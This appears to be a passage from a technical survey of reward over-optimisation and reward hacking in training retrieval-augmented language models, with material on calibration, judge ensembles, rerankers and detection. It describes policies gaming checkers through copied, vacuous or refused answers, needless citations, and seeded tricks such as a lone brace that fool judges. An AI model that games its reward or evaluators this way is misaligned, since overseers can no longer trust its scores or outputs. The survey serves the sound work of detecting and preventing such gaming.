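Either change alone leaves most accepted claims supported, but the two together make the signal nearly useless while lowering the reward only from 0.74 to 0.66. If 65% of the unsupported claims passed, the reward would be slightly higher than the original 0.74, even though more than half of the accepted claims would be unsupported.

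Such shifts can happen without deliberate gaming. For example, VERITAS's small judge became less reliable on an agent whose style was not in its training data.

A calibrated probability also becomes inaccurate when the share of supported claims changes. If 80% of claims were supported when the checker was calibrated, the prior odds of support were 4 to 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence in the score multiplied the prior odds by 2.25. If only 40% of new claims are supported, the prior odds are 2 to 3, and the same evidence raises them to 1.5 to 1. The checker still returns 0.9, but only 60% of such claims are supported.

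### Recalibrating on the policy's own answers

The direct remedy is to sample claims from the current policy, have people label them, and refit the scores. Two simple methods work on the logit $z$, the score before the sigmoid function. Temperature scaling divides it by a constant $T$, and Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset:

$$p = \sigma(z/T) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = \sigma(az + b)$$

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence, but it never moves a score across 0.5, so a reward that counts sentences scoring above 0.5 would not change. Platt scaling includes an offset that can move scores across the threshold. In the example above, an offset of $-\ln 6$ would turn 0.9 into the correct 0.6.

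Both methods work well when the fitting data resemble the data the methods are applied to. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) reports that temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.183 to 0.013 on one set of shopping searches, with accuracy unchanged at 57.1%, and from 0.292 to 0.070 on another set.

Calibration can fail when the test data differ from the data used to fit it. Dinzinger and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on MS MARCO queries, which have about one relevant passage each, and applied it to test queries with many more. The calibrated probabilities were far too low, and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 fell to 0.08 or less for every reranker. A calibration fitted before training could similarly become inaccurate as the policy's share of unsupported claims changes.

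Fresh labels are therefore essential. Estimating a false-accept rate of 10% to within about four points requires about 200 unsupported claims, which means labeling about 1,000 randomly chosen claims if one in five is unsupported. None of these studies recalibrated a reward during training. Recalibration with a positive slope also preserves the order of the scores, so a checker that scores a misleading sentence above an honest one will still do so afterwards.

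### Abstaining near the threshold

When a sentence's score is uncertain, for instance between 0.4 and 0.6, a trainer can also set its advantage to zero or send it to a stronger judge. This helps only if the checker's errors cluster near the threshold.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's confidence scores help decide which verdicts to send to another model. In a test by do Rosario and Atef, sending Jev's least confident verdicts to Astra gave an accuracy of 74.1 at about a third of the cost of using Astra for everything. Sending the same share of claims at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence added nothing measurable. The combination also accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, more than Astra alone.

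Liu and colleagues passed uncertain cases through a series of decision models and report gains of 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model on three of five error types. They used their test data to choose how many cases to pass on, which makes the gains look larger. In Do Rosario and Atef's experiment, choosing the threshold that way added 1.7 points.

Requiring strong confidence from more than one model looks more promising. When both of Hobbs and Hinson's cheaper models confidently accepted a claim, human annotators had also labeled it supported 98.7% of the time. But these cases made up only a fifth of the claims, and most of the benchmark comes from RAGTruth, where 92% of claims are supported anyway. Abstaining when confidence is low also doesn't protect against a policy that has learned to write unsupported claims the checker confidently accepts.

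### Combining several judges

An ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on entailment, the task on which many support checkers are trained. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the number of independent votes among $k$ judges is

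$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% on one dataset, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two others it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Even its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree, so judges may share fewer errors on clearer claims.

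Hobbs and Hinson, who sell their combined system, found that it shifts the balance between false accepts and false rejects more than it improves accuracy. Averaged over eleven datasets, one of its components had 33.4% false accepts and 10.9% false rejects, while the combined system had 22.8% and 18.1%. That shift may make it a better reward if accepting unsupported claims does more harm than rejecting sound ones.

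*JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases in which a panel judging without evidence agrees to accept a corrupted claim, and checks the riskiest of these verdicts against sources. These shared false accepts matter most in training, because a policy rewarded by the panel earns nothing for a claim that only one of nine judges wrongly accepts.

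## Over-optimisation of learned scores and how it is detected

A checker that makes few errors on average can still be unreliable when a system keeps only the highest-scoring answers. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the checker overrates it, so selecting the highest scores also tends to select answers that the checker greatly overrates.

### Why the best score is partly error

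Write an answer's score as its true quality plus an error, $\hat r = r + e$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what a given score then implies. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and both average zero, the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat r] = \hat r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

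If a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores 2.5 on average. Its quality averages only 1.25, and the rest is error. Testing the reward model on randomly chosen answers would not reveal this gap, because their errors average zero.

In this simple model, quality still rises with the score, but half as fast. Quality falls only when there is a further problem, such as errors that grow as optimisation reaches more unusual answers, or a score that can be raised by making answers worse. Faithfulness rewards have the second problem, as seen in the very short answers that plain GRPO produced.

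### How far best-of-n moves the answers

Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but it does change which answers reach the user. To measure the change, rank all possible answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank $u$ of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the rank of the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

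$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the chosen answer. For $n = 16$ the divergence is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84. It is 3.17 for the 64 samples that WebGPT and GopherCite used, and only 10.0 for 60,000 samples. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. Ties are common when the score is the share of supported sentences, and the true divergence is then smaller.

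### The curves of 2022 and later tests

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how quality changes as optimisation continues, which would have taken far too many human judgements. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its score the gold score. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and optimised a policy against each proxy. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed two curves:

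$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at about 1,400 samples, but 16 samples already give 79% of the maximum gain, so there would be little reason to use close to 1,400.

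Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted at 60,000. They also found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same divergence can mean different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. A KL penalty only made the policy stop moving earlier, without improving the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

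Later work broadly supports the curves, with some exceptions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a ceiling on the gain available from $M$ comparisons within a KL budget $K$:

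$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In their model, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, a larger KL budget can't add anything that the preference data doesn't support. A curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. If the ceiling applied to RAG, more preference data would raise it, but slowly. Training on RAG-Reward's 35,000 pairs instead of RAGferee's 4,000 would raise it by 11% with $p = 1$, and by 22% with $p = 0.01$.

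True quality does not always decline as optimisation increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible courses: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds reward hacking under best-of-n on some datasets but not on others.

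When a decline does occur, lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers can help. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-n sampled more answers. Subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each answer's score removed the decline.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty depends on how much the policy's probabilities change, regardless of how large the errors in the reward are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can therefore fail to prevent over-optimisation when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

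Suppose the reward model overrates the starting policy's answers by $t$ with a probability of about $1/t^2$. An answer overrated by 1,000 then appears about once in a million samples. A new policy that writes it once in a thousand samples, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 1, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.006. The starting policy writes an answer overrated by a million about once in a trillion samples. A new policy that writes it once in a million also raises the average reward by about 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.00001.

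The same gain therefore requires even less KL divergence when the answers are rarer and their errors larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can rise without limit while the divergence approaches zero, leaving quality no better than at the start. This is not possible when the errors are normally distributed. Raising the average by 1 through errors of ten standard deviations would then require writing those answers a tenth of the time, which means a KL divergence of about 5.

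More reassuringly, they also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to ever higher quality. Two reward models from that period, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, appeared to have light-tailed scores. A deliberate search found a text that the larger model scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the text was so unlikely that writing it 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 and reward by only about 0.02.

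The theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training produces them. This failure also requires an unbounded reward, so it cannot affect a support score that runs from 0 to 1. Raw scores from rerankers and preference models are unbounded, which is a good reason to rescale them to a fixed range before training.

A policy can still game a bounded score. Pham and colleagues found that, on one model, copying held steady under a KL penalty but refusals more than doubled. The reassuring theorem doesn't cover such cases because it assumes independence, whereas a support checker gives its highest scores disproportionately to copied and empty sentences.

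### Rerankers that score too many documents

Reranking a longer list of documents is similar to raising n in best-of-n sampling of answers. Each additional document might be the one the user needs, but it might also be a useless one that the reranker scores too highly.

*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight datasets. The five academic datasets were two parts each of the BRIGHT and BIRCO benchmarks, and SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts. The other three covered company filings, manufacturing documents and software documentation. The first search used BM25 or one of two embedding models, voyage-2 or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Four rerankers, from Jina, BGE, Cohere and Voyage AI, then scored lists that ran to more than 5,000 documents. Jina's was used only on the academic datasets.

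An experiment here means one search method and one reranker on one dataset. The measure is recall@10, the share of relevant documents that reach the top ten.

| Result | Academic (60 experiments) | Company (27 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking helps at some list length | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| It helps and never hurts | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| It helps most at the longest list | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| It helps, but the longest list is worse than no reranking | 53.3% | 44.4% |

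Rerankers usually improved results at some list length, but in about half of the experiments, reranking the longest list gave worse results than not reranking at all. List length also affects comparisons between products. In the first version of their paper, Jacob and colleagues report cases where one Voyage reranker beat another with 50 documents but lost to it with 500.

Some of the errors were what Jacob and colleagues call "phantom hits", documents with no apparent link to the query in words or meaning. For a claim about lactate levels in Gabonese children, Cohere's reranker ranked a text about a mouse model and a dishwashing apparatus fourth, although the embedding model had ranked it 4,616th. BGE's reranker ranked a trial of exercise for older people third for a query about a protein's binding site. Jacob and colleagues chose the examples from queries where longer lists had worsened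 the results, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. Reading the results persuaded them that missing relevance labels did not explain the errors.

One suspected cause of the decline is that rerankers see too few random documents in training. In one published recipe, the embedding model was trained with 16,384 randomly chosen irrelevant documents and the reranker with four. A reranker trained mostly on plausible candidates gets little training in rejecting absurd ones. GPT-4o-mini, which compared documents in groups of 20 instead of scoring each alone, kept improving up to 1,000 documents, so the decline doesn't affect all reranking methods.

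Evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary lists cause less trouble. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), going from 50 to 100 documents added only eight known relevant pairs and had effects on the final ranking too small to distinguish from zero. *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (2026) reports that choosing a length for each query can match the results of reranking 1,000 MS MARCO passages with about a fifteenth of the work. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the benefit levelled off and could reverse beyond 30 documents on one question set and 40 on another. That reranker reads the documents together, so the cause may be an overlong input rather than phantom hits.

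Using a reranker as a reward could make the problem worse. A policy that writes search queries tries many of them during training, and reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. If a query reliably retrieved phantom hits, training would push the policy to keep writing it. None of these reranking experiments trained a policy, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Rubric rewards: complete answers with more mistakes

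*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked over-optimisation through whole training runs. For each question, a rubric lists weighted criteria, such as naming a drug's main side effect. A verifier model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same criteria as the verifiers, but its judgements were not used as reward. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of criteria, and the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

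To distinguish learning from reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the verifier had begun to accept since the previous checkpoint. They calculated the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Rejected, medical | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

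With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the policy had stopped improving. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint. The share of wrong credits under the weak verifier grew by a similar amount with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, so the larger policies were no more resistant.

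The two verifiers made mostly the same kinds of error, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of these errors, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion.

A second problem remained even with better verification, because a verifier can correctly apply an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. The table gives the changes on the panel's seven-point scales.

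| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including specified content, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. HealthBench also puts about three-quarters of its weight on included content, so the steady improvement on that benchmark may partly reflect the same bias. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not test different weights, so the rubric's imbalance is a plausible but untested explanation for the longer answers and additional false claims.

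The experiments involved no retrieved passages, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to RAG. The closest RAG equivalent is a coverage reward such as RioRAG's checklist, which also mainly rewards what an answer includes. A faithfulness reward instead favours answers that include less.

The verifier errors probably carry over more directly. The designer passage supports only the first half of "Ines Falk designed the bridge, which opened in May 1913", but a checker that accepts half-met criteria might accept the whole claim. Accepting a claim because a passage is on the same topic would be the familiar mistake of treating relevance as support.

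### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

Testing a judge for loopholes before training shows which patterns it wrongly accepts, but a policy can only exploit a loophole that it samples. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, define a pattern's exposure as how often the starting policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded less than once per step on average. The first should become common in the model's answers sooner, although a test of the judge alone would show a higher error rate on the second.

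Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 known tricks, such as answering with only an opening brace or only "Thought process:". The original policy produced these tricks in 19 of 174,760 answers, so they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with tricks mixed in. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates among the tricks to separate how often a trick appeared from how well it worked.

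| Test | Runs with a first exploit | Exposure named it | False-acceptance rate named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 of 36 | 12 | 6 |
| One trick blocked by a rule | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Only two tricks added | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 |

Lyu and colleagues recorded the predictions in the last two rows before training. In five of the twelve main runs, the winning trick was neither the most frequent nor the most readily accepted, so neither factor alone would have predicted it. A judge's general accuracy was also a poor predictor of exploitation. One specialised verifier was more accurate than the model it came from, yet policies exploited the verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one.

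Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. If a fraction $q$ of the eight answers in a GRPO group earns a reward of 1, each of those answers receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems, which gave accepted answers an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two-thirds on easy problems, where the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Training therefore reinforces a successful trick far more when honest attempts usually fail.

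The method predicts only the first exploit, and other tricks later took over some runs. It also requires a list of tricks to look for. For RAG, an obvious list would be copied, vague or off-topic sentences, and needless citations and refusals. These would not need to be seeded, because the untrained models already write most of them often. Questions that the passages can't answer would correspond to hard problems. Whether exposure predicts the order of exploits in RAG is untested.

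### Detecting over-optimisation in a RAG model

Training reward can't reveal over-optimisation, because the reward rises whether or not it is happening. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the reward peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop training earlier.

A held-out evaluator from another model family catches errors specific to the training checker. When both score the same answers at every checkpoint, a widening gap between their scores is a sign of over-optimisation. An evaluator from the same family could miss the same errors as the checker, and even different families share many errors, as shown by the nine judges that amounted to about two independent votes. The evaluator's threshold also needs checking on current answers, as with any support score.

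An evaluator built on a different model can still miss over-optimisation if it receives the same instructions as the training reward. The panel that preferred the rubric-trained model changed its verdict when it judged without the rubric. A RAG developer who trains a model to give answers supported by the retrieved text should therefore also have the held-out evaluator check whether each answer is correct and addresses the question.

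Simple counts take very little compute and can be run on every answer. Answer length, copied text, vacuous sentences, refusals and citations per sentence can each reveal a known way of gaming the reward. A developer should track several of them together and watch for both increases and decreases, because policies have gamed rewards by writing less as well as more. Like CoRe's promotion gate, these counts detect only symptoms that the developer anticipated, and a change in length may reflect a real improvement.

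A trained detector can look for less obvious signs of over-optimisation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a reward model and another to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The detector then lowers the reward for suspicious answers. This reduced flattery, excess length and cheating on code tests, but the study did not test grounding. Once the detector affects the reward, the policy also learns to satisfy the detector, which can then no longer serve as a held-out evaluator.

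Human audits can catch errors that all the models share, including accurate sentences combined in a misleading way, but they need large samples. To detect a rise in unsupported sentences from 10% to 15% with 80% reliability, people would need to label about 700 independently sampled sentences at each of two checkpoints. When time is limited, it is better to label both a random sample, which estimates the overall rate, and sentences on which the training checker and the held-out evaluator disagree. Annotators need the full source page as well as the quotation, because a selective quotation can mislead people as well as models.

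Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the highest held-out quality rather than the highest reward. For best-of-n, the number of samples can be chosen the same way on a labelled validation set. This prevents later damage but can't repair a reward that was wrong from the start. If support rises while completeness falls from the first step, no checkpoint is best on both, and someone has to decide how much completeness to give up for more support.

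Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal from the policy itself. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much less likely those answers became when the rubric was removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. The signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's rubric score, and its best point came within 100 training steps of the panel's. A RAG version could replace the rubric with an instruction to stay within the passages, though these experiments did not test this. Because the signal measures only how well the policy has learned its instructions, it would not detect when those instructions leave out factual correctness.
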